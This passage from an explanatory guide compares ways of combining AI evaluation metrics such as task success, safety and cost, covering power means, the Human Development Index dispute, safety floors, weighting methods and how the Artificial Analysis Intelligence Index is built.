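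| Weighted sum | w1·v1 + w2·v2 | 65 | 62 | 65 |
| Weighted geometric mean | v1^w1 × v2^w2 | 60 | 62 | 60 |
| Weighted harmonic mean | 1 / (w1/v1 + w2/v2) | 55.4 | 62 | 55.4 |
| Minimum | the lower of v1 and v2 | 40 | 62 | 40 |
| Safety floor of 60 | weighted sum, but only if safety is at least 60 | excluded | 62 | 65 |
| Strict priority for safety | compare safety, use success only to break ties | third | second | first |

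B comes first under the minimum. It also comes first under the geometric mean when the weight on success is between 0.46 and 0.54, and under the harmonic mean when that weight is between 0.36 and 0.64.

The first four rules belong to one family, the power means:

M = (w1·v1^p + w2·v2^p)^(1/p).

Setting p = 1 gives the weighted sum, and p = −1 gives the harmonic mean. The result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p goes to −∞. With equal weights, B wins whenever p is below about 0.4.

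The value of p controls how much a high score on one metric can make up for a low score on another. One point on metric 1 is worth (w1/w2) × (v2/v1)^(1 − p) points on metric 2. For model A, with equal weights, one more point of safety is worth one point of success under the weighted sum, 2.25 points under the geometric mean and 5.1 under the harmonic mean. For C, which has 90 on safety, the corresponding values are 1, 0.44 and 0.20 points of success. Under the minimum, no amount of extra success raises A's combined score.

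Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, chose the harmonic mean to combine a model's accuracy with its efficiency, a measure of how brief its answers are. A model with perfect accuracy and 10% efficiency gets 0.55 from the arithmetic mean, 0.32 from the geometric mean and 0.18 from the harmonic mean. They argue incorrectly that the harmonic mean never exceeds the lower of the two results, which is 0.10 in this example. They are also wrong that no comparable smooth mean penalises imbalance more. A power mean with p = −2 gives 0.14, so an evaluator who wants a harsher penalty could use that instead.

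There are situations in which each of these formulas is simply the right calculation:

- The weighted sum fits metrics that describe separate jobs. If 70% of a company's requests are for code and 30% are for translation, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give the expected share of requests that succeed.
- A product fits steps that must all succeed. A model that finds the right document 90% of the time and summarises it correctly 40% of the time gets both right in 36% of cases, if the steps are independent. With 62% on each step it would be 38%. The plain product gives the same ranking as the equal-weight geometric mean.
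- The harmonic mean fits speeds. A system that processes half its pages at 90 an hour and the other half at 40 an hour averages 55.4 an hour.
- The minimum fits guarantees. A public service that must work in every official language may care most about the language in which the model does worst. But the rule ignores everything else, so a model with 41 on both metrics would beat A.

Many published scores use a harmonic or geometric mean when none of this applies, because their makers want to discourage models with uneven scores. That aim is legitimate, but how strongly to penalise unevenness is a value judgement, as is the choice of weights.

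### Zero points and the Human Development Index

A geometric mean needs a meaningful zero. Changing a metric's unit, say from dollars to cents, multiplies every model's score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Moving the zero point can change the ranking. Suppose the evaluators assign value 0 to a safety score of 30% instead of 0%. The safety values of A, B and C become 14, 46 and 86, and their equal-weight geometric means become 36, 53 and 59, so C overtakes B. The evaluators could cancel the effect of the new zero point by adjusting the weights in a weighted sum, but generally not in a geometric mean.

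Min-max scaling works particularly badly with a product. It gives the worst listed model on each metric a 0, which makes that model's product zero even if it was only slightly worse than the next model.

The best-known dispute over a change of formula concerns the Human Development Index, in which the United Nations Development Programme combines life expectancy, education and income. In 2010 the index switched from the arithmetic mean of the three to the geometric mean, so that a high value on one would no longer make up for a low value on another at a constant rate. Rodríguez, then head of research at the office that produces the index, defended the change in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010). He argued that the less a country has of something, the more it should gain from an improvement.

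Ravallion's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011) reports that the index's new formula, a geometric mean, valued an extra year of life expectancy at $0.51 of annual income per person in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. Zimbabwe could therefore raise its index by increasing annual income by $0.52 per person, even if life expectancy fell by a year. The value of a year was more than 17,000 times higher in the richest countries than in the poorest, though incomes differed by a factor of 460. The new formula lowered the value of a year for all but eight of 169 countries.

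The cause is visible in the algebra. The index takes the logarithm of income before averaging, so under the geometric mean one year of life expectancy is worth

Y × ln(Y/Y0) / (L − L0)

dollars, where Y is income per person, L is life expectancy, and Y0 and L0 are the zero points. Zimbabwe's income was about $176, barely above the zero point of $163, and its life expectancy was 47, against a zero point of 20. That makes 176 × 0.077 / 27, or about $0.50. With the same anchors, the arithmetic mean would have valued the year at about $18. Zimbabwe was so close to zero on income that a tiny rise was a large proportional gain, and a geometric mean rewards proportional gains.

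An AI score can go wrong in the same way. Under an equal-weight geometric mean, a model that solves 2% of tasks and properly handles 90% of unsafe requests gets the same score as one that solves 4% and properly handles 45%. Few buyers would accept a model that properly handles half as many unsafe requests in order to gain two percentage points in task success.

Rodríguez replied that the index measures capabilities (what people are able to do and be) and is neither a utility function nor a measure of social welfare. On this view, the exchange rates only show that income adds little to capabilities in rich countries, and it is a mistake to read them as values of life. He also thought the new formula had little practical effect. Africa's average was 62.3% of the world's under the new formula and would have been 64.1% under the old one.

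Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, answered that exchange rates are key properties of any composite index. Anyone who objects to perfect substitution is objecting to an exchange rate, so they can't consistently call the rates irrelevant. That seems right, at least for an index that governments use to judge their progress, because a label such as "capabilities" doesn't change which policies raise the number.

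Ravallion preferred an index that adds up curved values to a return to the old formula. In such an index, each extra unit on a component counts for less than the one before, without the extreme exchange rates near zero. In his later article, *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), he also objected that the new index valued extra schooling at many times its economic return. But *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* found that his preferred kind of index ranked countries less sensibly than the official one, despite its more sensible exchange rates.

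The additive and multiplicative versions of the official index rank countries almost identically (correlation 0.999), so comparing only the rankings would not have revealed the dispute.

### Averaging ratios

Engineers comparing computers met a related problem. They often divided each computer's running time on a test by a reference machine's time, then averaged the ratios across tests. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, showed that the arithmetic mean of these ratios can rank the computers differently depending on the reference machine, and recommended the geometric mean.

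Suppose model P takes 10 seconds on one task and 40 on another, while model Q takes 20 on each. Dividing Q's times by P's gives 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so Q looks 25% slower. Dividing P's times by Q's instead gives 0.5 and 2, which also average 1.25, so P looks 25% slower. The geometric mean of either pair is 1, so the models tie whichever one is the reference.

That makes the comparison consistent, but not necessarily useful. P needs 50 seconds in total for the two tasks and Q needs 40, so a user who runs each task equally often should prefer Q. When the raw quantities share a unit and the user's mix of tasks is known, adding the quantities is better than averaging ratios.

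When the mix of tasks is unknown, the geometric mean has the advantage that a benchmark's length doesn't affect the ranking. Doubling the number of questions in a benchmark multiplies every model's result by the same factor. Yang and Armour (2026) used the geometric mean for this reason in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, which measured the energy use of 86 models on seven benchmarks. In a plain total, the coding test LiveCodeBench typically accounted for 25–29% of the energy and the instruction-following test IFEval for 3–5%. The order of the models was nearly the same under both methods, with correlations of 0.985 to 0.995.

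They decided against dividing benchmark scores by energy because the ratio can favour low-energy models that do very little. Dividing by cost has the same problem. Model A solves 90% of tasks at $2.00 per task, or 45 points per dollar, while a model that solves 5% at $0.01 per task gets 500 points per dollar. Dividing by cost is the same as multiplying by its inverse, so halving the cost exactly makes up for halving the success rate.

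### Floors and strict priorities

A floor prevents a high score on one metric from making up for a score below a chosen level on another. It doesn't limit such tradeoffs above that level. A safety floor of 60 removes A, and the winner then depends on how the evaluators rank the remaining models. C beats B by 65 to 62 on the equal-weight sum, but B beats C by 62 to 40 on success alone. Buyers often want the most capable model that is safe enough, and no weighted sum of these two metrics gives the same result as that rule.

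Floors suit legal limits and other requirements that have a real threshold. Elsewhere, they make small differences in score too important. A 60% floor, for example, excludes a model that scores 59.9% but gives full credit to one that scores 60.1%. This matters more because test results are uncertain. If B's true safety rate is 62% and the test has 100 requests, B will fall below 60% by chance about 30% of the time. With 1,000 requests, the risk is about 9%.

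Evaluators can also combine a floor with a mean that favours balance. *Robust Metric Aggregation for Foundation Models* (Wang, 2025) proposes a harmonic or geometric mean as the base score, a penalty for any metric that has fallen since an earlier version of the model, and a separate flag for metrics below a threshold. The flag is the most useful part because it identifies which metric failed. Some current indices apply a floor to individual tasks, scoring a task zero if the model broke a rule during it.

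A strict priority order, which economists call lexicographic, allows no compensation between metrics. If safety comes first, a model with 91% on safety and 0% on success beats C. The economist Debreu showed in the 1950s that no numerical function can represent such an order when both metrics vary continuously. When results are whole percentages, 101 × safety + success works, because one point of safety always outweighs 100 points of success. In that case, a strict priority is a weighted sum with an extreme weight, and few people hold preferences that extreme about anything they measure with error.

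Treating small differences as ties can make preferences circular. Suppose safety decides unless two models are within five points of each other on safety, in which case success decides. Take three models with safety scores of 70, 66 and 62 and success scores of 50, 60 and 70. The second beats the first and the third beats the second, both on success, but the first beats the third on safety. No value function can represent these preferences. Fixed safety bands, such as 60–69 and 70–79, avoid the circle, but a model with a safety score of 70 again beats one with 69 whatever their success scores.

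### Preferential independence

An additive value function is suitable only if the trade-off between any two metrics doesn't depend on the level of the others. Decision theorists call this preferential independence. Debreu proved in 1960 that if at least three metrics matter, preferences vary continuously, and every group of metrics meets this condition, an additive value function can represent those preferences. With only two metrics, a somewhat stronger condition is necessary. Keeney and Raiffa (1976), in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, turned the theorem into a practical procedure for interviewing decision makers.

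An evaluator can test the condition by asking a buyer how much more per task they would pay for a model that solves 80% of tasks than for one that solves 60%, if both handle 90% of unsafe requests properly. The evaluator then asks the same question with both models handling 30% properly. If the answers differ, no additive function of success, safety and cost will fit the buyer's preferences, whatever its weights or curves.

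The theorem also covers the geometric and harmonic means, because each ranks models exactly as a weighted sum does. The logarithm of a weighted geometric mean is w1·ln(v1) + w2·ln(v2), a weighted sum of logarithms. The harmonic mean gives the same ranking as a weighted sum of the values −1/v. B can win a weighted sum of curved values like these, even though it can't win one of straight-line values. Choosing a mean is therefore partly the same decision as choosing the curves for single metrics. Evaluators who put cost on a logarithmic scale and then take a geometric mean curve the cost scale twice, as the Human Development Index did with income.

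Safety and capability can break the condition outright. Suppose 1% of the requests to a model are dangerous. Completing an ordinary task is worth $1, and completing a dangerous one does $200 of damage. When the model fails to handle a dangerous request properly, it completes the request as often as it completes ordinary tasks. If s is the success rate and h is the share of dangerous requests that the model handles properly, the expected value per request is

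V = 0.99·s − 0.01 × 200 × s × (1 − h) = s × (0.99 − 2(1 − h)).

At h = 90%, raising success by ten points adds 7.9 cents. At h = 40%, it subtracts 2.1 cents, because the model also completes more dangerous requests, and the damage from those outweighs the benefit of completing more ordinary ones. Extra capability lowers the value whenever h is below 50.5%. The values are −$0.19 for A, $0.14 for B and $0.32 for C.

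None of the means in the table can represent this, because none of them gives a lower score for higher success. A safety floor near 50% would at least exclude the models for which capability does harm. A better solution is to change the metrics to ordinary tasks completed and dangerous requests completed, which a weighted sum fits exactly. A completes 54% of dangerous requests, B 24% and C 4%. Like AgentHarm, this measure gives weak models better scores, so it estimates damage correctly but is misleading as a test of good behaviour.

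### How much the formula changes real rankings

In recent comparisons on AI benchmarks, the choice of mean made little difference. In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on long inputs and combined three category scores with a harmonic mean. For inputs up to 128,000 tokens (pieces of words), switching to the arithmetic or geometric mean produced rankings that had a correlation of at least 0.995 with the original, and no model moved more than three places. Switching to the minimum changed the rankings more, with a correlation of 0.945 and moves of up to seven places.

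The formulas can still give very different scores. For a model with scores of 90, 90 and 30, the arithmetic mean is 70, the geometric mean is 62.4, the harmonic mean is 54.0 (Huang and colleagues print 50.6, an arithmetic error) and the minimum is 30. Rankings stay the same mainly because few real models have such uneven scores.

If a model's results have mean m and variance s², their equal-weight geometric mean is roughly m − s²/(2m), and their harmonic mean is roughly m − s²/m. The subtracted term penalizes uneven results. If this penalty is about the same for every model, it doesn't change their order.

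For most of the leading models in ATLAS, the harmonic mean was only slightly lower than the arithmetic mean. The gap was 0.4 points for the top model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and 1.2 for GPT-5.5. Kimi-Linear, which had unusually uneven category scores of 63, 48 and 29, moved the most. Its harmonic mean was 4.4 points lower, which put it in 24th place instead of 21st. Claude Opus 4.5, with nearly identical scores of 69, 70 and 71, ranked tenth under the harmonic mean but third under the minimum, because several models with higher averages scored lower in their worst category.

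These results probably understate how much the formula can matter, because Huang and colleagues changed only the last step, where the category scores are combined. Each category score was already an arithmetic mean of several results. On inputs up to a million tokens, GPT-5.2 scored 98 on learning from examples in the prompt and 31 on question answering, but both belong to the same category, so averaging removed much of the imbalance before the harmonic mean was applied.

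*ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) tested ten ways of prompting four models on moral judgement and on refusing the right requests. It ranked both the prompting methods and the models, but compared different means only for the ranking of methods. Switching from the harmonic mean to the arithmetic or geometric mean moved no method by more than one place, although some methods scored very differently on judgement and refusals. One method, which put the model through a series of thought experiments, scored 0.136 on judgement and 0.647 on refusals. Its combined score was 0.224 under the harmonic mean and 0.392 under the arithmetic mean. It came ninth both times, because its arithmetic mean was also far below that of the method in eighth place.

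The two best methods, both of which included worked examples in the prompt, beat the other eight on both scores. Any formula that rewards both scores would rank those two above the rest, so their position doesn't show whether the choice of mean is safe in general.

The formula matters when models have similar averages but very different profiles, which is likely when models that are strong on one metric tend to be weak on another. In the safety benchmarks described earlier, strict refusal and willingness to answer harmless requests have a correlation of about −0.7. Capability and low cost often trade off too. Model A leads model B by three points on the plain average of success and safety. Compared with that average, the geometric mean lowers A's score by about five points and the harmonic mean by about ten, but neither lowers B's, so B ranks higher under both.

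## Setting the weights

After choosing metrics, scales and a formula, a buyer still has to decide how much each metric should count. A metric's weight represents how much it is worth to go from one anchor on its scale to the other, so the buyer can't set it from the metric's importance alone. If the anchors for safety are 88% and 90%, safety should get a small weight, even if the buyer cares about safety more than anything else.

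*Multi-criteria analysis*, a UK government manual, illustrates this with a family choosing a toaster. The father cares most about even toasting. His daughter points out that every toaster on the shortlist is above average for evenness, so the best and worst differ little. The family gives evenness 15 points out of 100 and the £12 difference in price 30 points, though the father worries that 15 is too low. According to Parnell and Trainor (2009), many analysts who don't know the theory set weights by importance alone.

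### Swing weighting

Swing weighting asks how much a specific improvement is worth. For the three invented models it goes like this:

1. Fix the anchors. Here they are 0% and 100% for task success and for safety, and $4 and $0 for cost per task.
2. Describe a model at the worst anchor on every metric. It solves no tasks, handles no unsafe requests properly and costs $4 per task.
3. Ask the buyer which metric they would move from worst to best if they could move only one. That swing gets a rating of 100. Suppose the buyer picks safety.
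4. Ask how much each of the other swings is worth by comparison. Suppose the buyer rates success at 80 and cost at 20.
5. Divide each rating by the total, which is 200. The weights are 0.4 for success, 0.5 for safety and 0.1 for cost.

Model A then scores 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.610. B scores 0.633 and C scores 0.698.

The buyer should then check the trade-offs that the weights imply. One point of safety adds 0.005 to the score, one point of success adds 0.004 and each dollar saved per task adds 0.025. These weights imply that the buyer would pay $1 more per task for five more points of safety. They also imply that the buyer would be indifferent between a model with 100% success and 0% safety and one that costs the same with 0% success and 80% safety, since both get 0.4 from those two metrics. If either trade looks wrong, the buyer needs to change the ratings.

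The manual also describes a procedure for a team that needs a single set of weights. Everyone writes down a rating before any discussion, and then the group looks at the spread. The people with the highest and lowest ratings explain their reasons, and the decision maker or a few people with a broad view choose the final rating. This procedure suits colleagues with a common purpose better than parties whose interests conflict.

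### When the range changes

The three models' safety results run only from 40% to 90%. Suppose the evaluators make those figures the new anchors. A's safety value then falls from 0.40 to 0, B's falls from 0.62 to 0.44, and C's rises from 0.90 to 1.

| Safety anchors | Weights (success, safety, cost) | A | B | C | C's lead over B | One point of safety is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100% | 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.610 | 0.633 | 0.698 | 0.065 | 1.25 points of success |
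| 40–90% | 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.410 | 0.543 | 0.748 | 0.205 | 2.5 points of success |
| 40–90% | 0.53, 0.33, 0.13 | 0.547 | 0.577 | 0.663 | 0.086 | 1.25 points of success |

With the old weights, C's lead over B more than triples, though nobody's values have changed. The safety weight of 0.5 used to cover a range of 100 points and now covers a range of 50, so each point of safety counts twice as much.

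The buyer can fix this by rating the new swing, from 40% to 90%. With a straight-line value function, that swing is worth half as much as going from 0% to 100%, so its rating should be 50. Ratings of 80, 50 and 20 give the weights in the last row and restore the original trade-offs. C's lead is now 0.086 only because the ratings add up to 150 instead of 200, which makes every difference a third larger.

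Min-max scaling with fixed weights makes the same mistake, which is how adding model D reversed the ranking earlier.

People who re-rate their swings usually adjust too little. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reviews experiments on this. Some used an index that is 1 when people adjust their weights fully to a new range and 0 when they don't adjust at all. Two of the studies found averages of 0.34. In a third, by Fischer, the index was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weighting, and 0.63 to 0.78 when people stated trade-offs. For example, if the buyer above lowered the safety rating only from 100 to 80, one point of safety would be worth two points of success instead of 1.25.

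Monat concludes that evaluators should stop using the best and worst options on the shortlist as anchors. In one example, a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and chooses between cars at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the cheapest car scores 10 for price and the most expensive scores 0, the cheapest wins easily, even though it saves at most $200 and the others are at least as good on mileage, performance and style. Monat would instead ask the buyer to name an excellent price and a terrible one, say $12,000 and $20,000, and combine those anchors with plain importance ratings.

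The advice about anchors is good, but the case for importance ratings is weaker. Monat tested both methods on 42 people. With swing weights and shortlist anchors, six ranked the cheapest car above one that cost $100 more and was slightly better on mileage and style. Nobody did with Monat's method. Monat counts those six rankings as errors, but a person may reasonably prefer to save $100.

The participants' "terrible" prices also ranged from $22,000 to $60,000. If the excellent price is $18,000, moving the terrible anchor from $31,000 to $60,000 makes each dollar count less than a third as much, and an importance rating doesn't correct for that. It seems best to use wide, fixed anchors and still ask about the swings between them. The value scale only locates a model between the anchors, and the weight sets the value of the whole distance, so this doesn't adjust for the range twice, though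 Monat suspects it does.

### Ratings and pairwise comparisons

Direct rating, where people score each metric's importance from, say, 0 to 10, is quick, but the range problem fully applies to it. The same is true of budget allocation, where experts divide 100 points among the metrics. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends budget allocation for at most 10 to 12 metrics, because people become inconsistent when they have to weigh more.

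It also warns that experts may give points to whatever they think needs urgent action. An expert might give safety extra points because they believe developers neglect it. That could suit a score meant to steer development, but it would mislead someone choosing a model to buy.

Danielson's *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA* surveys methods for people who can't state exact trade-offs. These methods derive "surrogate weights" from less information, such as a ranking. A common one averages all the sets of weights that fit the ranking. With three metrics, every buyer gets weights of 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, from first-ranked to last. The buyer should rank the swings, not the metrics' names, or the range problem comes back.

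In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), the buyer compares each pair of metrics and says which is more important and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9. These ratings can be inconsistent. For example, a buyer might rate safety as twice as important as success, and success as twice as important as cost, but safety as only three times as important as cost, when the first two ratings imply four times.

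AHP finds a compromise by calculating the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios. With three metrics, that means multiplying each metric's ratios together, taking the cube root and dividing by the total:

- safety: (1 × 2 × 3)^(1/3) = 1.82, a weight of 0.54
- success: (1/2 × 1 × 2)^(1/3) = 1.00, a weight of 0.30
- cost: (1/3 × 1/2 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.55, a weight of 0.16.

With eight metrics the buyer makes 28 comparisons, although seven would be enough to fix the weights. The extra comparisons reduce the effect of any single mistake and let the buyer measure how inconsistent the answers are. But perfectly consistent answers can still ignore the metrics' ranges. The OECD handbook warns against reading AHP weights as importance, since they act as exchange rates in the score, yet in AHP the buyer compares metrics by importance. Comparing pairs of swings instead would solve this.

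### Choices and verdicts

In a choice experiment, also known as conjoint analysis, people choose between complete descriptions of options, and a statistical model works out which trade-offs best explain their choices. Suppose it estimates that each point of success adds 0.04 to a model's appeal, each point of safety 0.05 and each dollar saved 0.25. These are the same trade-offs as in the swing-weighting example. Compared with B, C has 22 points less success, 28 points more safety and a price 50 cents lower, so its advantage is

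−22 × 0.04 + 28 × 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.645.

In the usual logistic model, the share of people who choose C over B is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.645)), or 66%.

The range problem largely goes away because people see actual percentages and prices. But the method needs many respondents, the evaluator has to choose the form of the value function beforehand, and the results depend on who answers and how the questions are framed. Respondents who choose by their favourite metric alone also make the estimated trade-offs too extreme.

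Evaluators can also learn weights from verdicts on real outputs. Nathan, Guha and Kumar (2026) did this in *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI*, which tests how well 14 language models plan the steps needed to answer questions about call-centre data. An AI judge scored every plan on seven metrics. The researchers took sequences of revised plans for 80 questions and chose weights that made the total score rise over the last three versions in each sequence. The two largest weights, 20 points out of 100 each, went to correct formatting and to matching tools with instructions.

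The verdicts did not affect the main trade-off, between effectiveness and efficiency, because Nathan and colleagues had decided beforehand that four effectiveness metrics would share 70 points and three efficiency metrics would share 30. They describe the orderings as human-preferred, and experts did check the final plans. But an AI model produced the revisions by repeatedly criticising and editing each plan, so the weights may partly reflect that model's criteria.

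A verdict also carries little information. If a judge prefers C to B, that shows only that

0.28 × w(safety) + 0.125 × w(cost) > 0.22 × w(success).

The weights 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 satisfy this, but so do equal weights, and so does putting all the weight on safety. More verdicts narrow the range of possible weights, unless the metrics rise and fall together. If each revision improves both the format and the choice of tools, nobody can tell which improvement made the judge prefer it. A choice experiment avoids this problem by using invented options that are good on one metric and bad on the other.

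### The case for equal weights

The OECD says that most composite indicators use equal weights, and that this isn't the same as having no weights. With the anchors used here, equal weights would make a price cut from $4 to $0 worth as much as a rise in safety from 0% to 100%, so each dollar saved would be worth 25 percentage points of safety.

The best argument for equal weights comes from Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. One case uses test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of each student's college to predict how professors would later rate 111 psychology graduate students. The three measures, standardised and weighted equally, correlated 0.48 with the later ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for statistically fitted weights, tested on students who weren't used in the fitting. It was 0.19 for the admissions committee's own ratings,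 though only 23 students had comparable committee ratings.

Dawes explains that people are good at choosing the right measures and knowing whether higher or lower is better on each, but bad at combining them. Fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample, so they need about 15 to 20 observations per measure to beat equal weights. With ten benchmarks, that means about 150 to 200 models with a known outcome.

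Equal weights also do well because the exact weights often hardly matter. If three standardised metrics have a correlation of 0.7 between each pair, a score with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has a correlation of 0.98 with the equal-weight score. This falls to 0.85 if the metrics are uncorrelated, and to 0.67 if each pair has a correlation of −0.3. So equal weights are safe for similar capability tests but risky for metrics that trade off, such as success and cost.

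A more basic limit is that Dawes was predicting outcomes that could later be measured. This fits an evaluator who wants to forecast which model will do well in a new job, but no later measurement can show how much safety a buyer should give up for a dollar. For prediction, a blog post with the same title as Dawes's article, *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, suggests fitting the weights but pulling them towards equality as a compromise, though its author hadn't tried it.

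### Weights from variance

Statistical methods such as principal component analysis and factor analysis derive weights from the results alone. The OECD handbook says that these weights only correct for overlap between metrics and don't measure importance. Some AI indices go further than these methods by fitting a model of ability to the results.

If two capability tests have a correlation of 0.8 and a safety test is uncorrelated with either, the first principal component gives the capability tests equal weights and the safety test a weight of zero, because safety scores don't vary with the others. The handbook's method keeps several components and weights each by the variance it explains, which gives 0.32 to each capability test and 0.36 to safety. Neither safety weight reflects how much harm an unsafe answer does.

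The handbook compares several methods on the Technology Achievement Index, which combines eight indicators for 23 countries. The table shows three of the weights and two of the ranks.

| Method | Patents | Technology exports | University | Korea's rank | Netherlands' rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 5 | 6 |
| Factor analysis | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 5 | 6 |
| Budget allocation | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 4 | 8 |
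| AHP | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 2 | 11 |

Finland came first under all four methods, but the Netherlands could be sixth or eleventh depending on the method. Extracting the factors in a different way cut the weight of the university indicator from 0.16 to 0.02.

Another method, called "benefit of the doubt", gives each country the weights most favorable to it. Under this method, Finland, the United States and Sweden tied for first. The three invented models would also tie, because each ranks first under some set of weights.

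### Effective weight

A metric's effective weight is how much it moves the ranking. This depends on the metric's assigned weight, how much the models differ on the metric, and how it correlates with the other metrics.

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, measure a metric's influence on the composite score by how much the score's variance would fall, on average, if that metric were held fixed. When the relationship between the metric and the score is a straight line, this is their squared correlation. They imagine a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work.

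| Staff results | Publications | Teaching | Administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same spread, no correlations | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Publications have seven times the variance | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Same spread, teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

(The second row shows 0.11 where Paruolo and colleagues print 0.016, because the three numbers have to add up to 1 when the metrics are uncorrelated.) In the last row, teaching has almost three times the influence of publications, although both have the same weight and spread. Two coding tests and one safety test would behave the same way.

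Real indices show similar gaps between a component's weight and its influence. In the 2009 Human Development Index, school enrolment had a weight of 11% and income had 33%, but holding either fixed would have cut the variance of the index by about the same amount, 81% and 84%. The components were all so closely correlated that Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, two components had equal weights of 2/7, but fixing one would have cut the variance by about two thirds and fixing the other by less than a tenth, because some of the components were negatively correlated.

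They also tried to find weights that would give each metric its stated importance. In four of the five indices they examined, this required at least one negative weight, so the score would have gone down when a country or university improved on that metric.

In the call-centre study, formatting and matching tools with instructions are worth 20 points each. But in one of the study's two set-ups, the top four models differ by 5.6 points on formatting and only 1.6 on matching tools, and they rank in the same order overall as they do on formatting. Claude Sonnet 4 is fourth with 79.9 points, but would be first without the formatting points.

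Such a gap can be a fault, depending on what the weights were meant to express. A publisher who announces that safety counts for half of a score has misled readers if safety hardly affects the ranking. But weights from swing questions state trade-offs, which can be right even when a metric has little influence.

Suppose success and safety have equal weights and are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 20 and 5 points. Success then accounts for 94% of the variance in the score. For both to contribute equally, the weights would have to be 0.8 on safety and 0.2 on success, which makes one point of safety worth four points of success. A buyer who values a point of each equally should keep the equal weights and accept that these models differ mainly in success.

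A metric's influence is also hard to judge when metrics trade off. With the swing weights from the start of this section, the three models rank C, B, A, the reverse of their order on success, even though success has a weight of 0.4. Success still has a large effect, because without it C's lead over A would be 0.29 instead of 0.09.

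## How two published AI indices are built

Two widely used indices of AI capability set their weights differently. Artificial Analysis chooses the weights of its Intelligence Index and publishes them as percentages. For the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI chooses only the benchmarks, and a statistical model determines how much each result counts.

### What goes into the Intelligence Index

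Version 5.0.1 of the index, from November 2026, is a weighted sum of scores on nine tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sorts the tests into four categories and gives each category 25% of the weight.

| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Size | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | produce files for long business projects | 91 tasks | 15% |
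| | AutomationBench-AA | carry out workflows across business apps | 657 tasks | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | answer questions about long professional documents | 100 tasks | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | make changes to open-source software | 132 tasks | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | do technical jobs in a command-line terminal | 66 tasks | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | carry out research workflows in a terminal | 70 tasks | 15% |
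| | CritPt v2, hard subset | solve research-level physics problems | 40 problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | recall facts, or admit to not knowing them | 3,000 questions | 10% accuracy, 5% non-hallucination |
| | HLE-Diamond | answer expert-level exam questions | 1,000 questions | 10% |

Most of the results are already percentages, so their anchors are simply 0% and 100%. AA-Briefcase is the exception, because it produces an Elo rating. AI judges compare two models' files for the quality of the analysis and the presentation, and the share of checklist items that each model passes also feeds into the rating. The index converts the rating with

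v = (Elo − 500) / 2000

and then clamps it, so that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1. The anchors are therefore 500 and 2500. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest rating when version 5 came out, 1812, which gives a value of 0.656 and 9.8 of the 15 available index points.

Elo ratings normally shift as new models join the list. To keep old index scores from changing, Artificial Analysis freezes the rating it uses in the index when it adds a model. Raschka points out in *AA Intelligence Index* that the rating on a model's page can still change later, so a total recalculated from the page may not match the official one. The company may also move the two anchors as models improve.

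### The exchange rates it implies

The index runs from 0 to 100, so one percentage point on a test with a weight of 10% adds 0.1 index points. For tests with other weights, the gain is proportional to the weight.

| Improvement | Index points gained |
|---|---|
| 10 points on FrontierCode 2.0 or Terminal-Bench-Science | 1.5 |
| 10 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, CritPt v2, HLE-Diamond or AA-Omniscience accuracy | 1.0 |
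| 100 Elo points on AA-Briefcase | 0.75 |
| 10 points on AutomationBench-AA or GDP.pdf | 0.5 |
| 10-point fall in the hallucination rate | 0.5 |

A 10-point fall in the hallucination rate therefore raises the index by the same amount as a five-point gain on Terminal-Bench 4.0, or about three of its 66 tasks. For AA-Briefcase, a gain of 100 Elo points raises v by 0.05, which adds 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 points to the index, the same as a five-point gain on FrontierCode. Under the usual Elo formula, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of comparisons.

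The tests vary greatly in length, so the effect of a single question on the index does too. Solving one CritPt problem on every attempt adds 0.25 index points, as much as answering 25 HLE-Diamond questions correctly.

Non-hallucination has a weight of only 5%, but a model can move through most of that metric's range just by changing when it declines to answer. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model doesn't get right, including those it declines. A model that can answer half the questions correctly and declines the rest earns 0.5 × 10 + 1 × 5 = 10 index points. If it instead guesses on the rest and gets one in five right, its accuracy rises to 60%, but its hallucination rate rises to 100%, so it earns 0.6 × 10 + 0 × 5 = 6 points.

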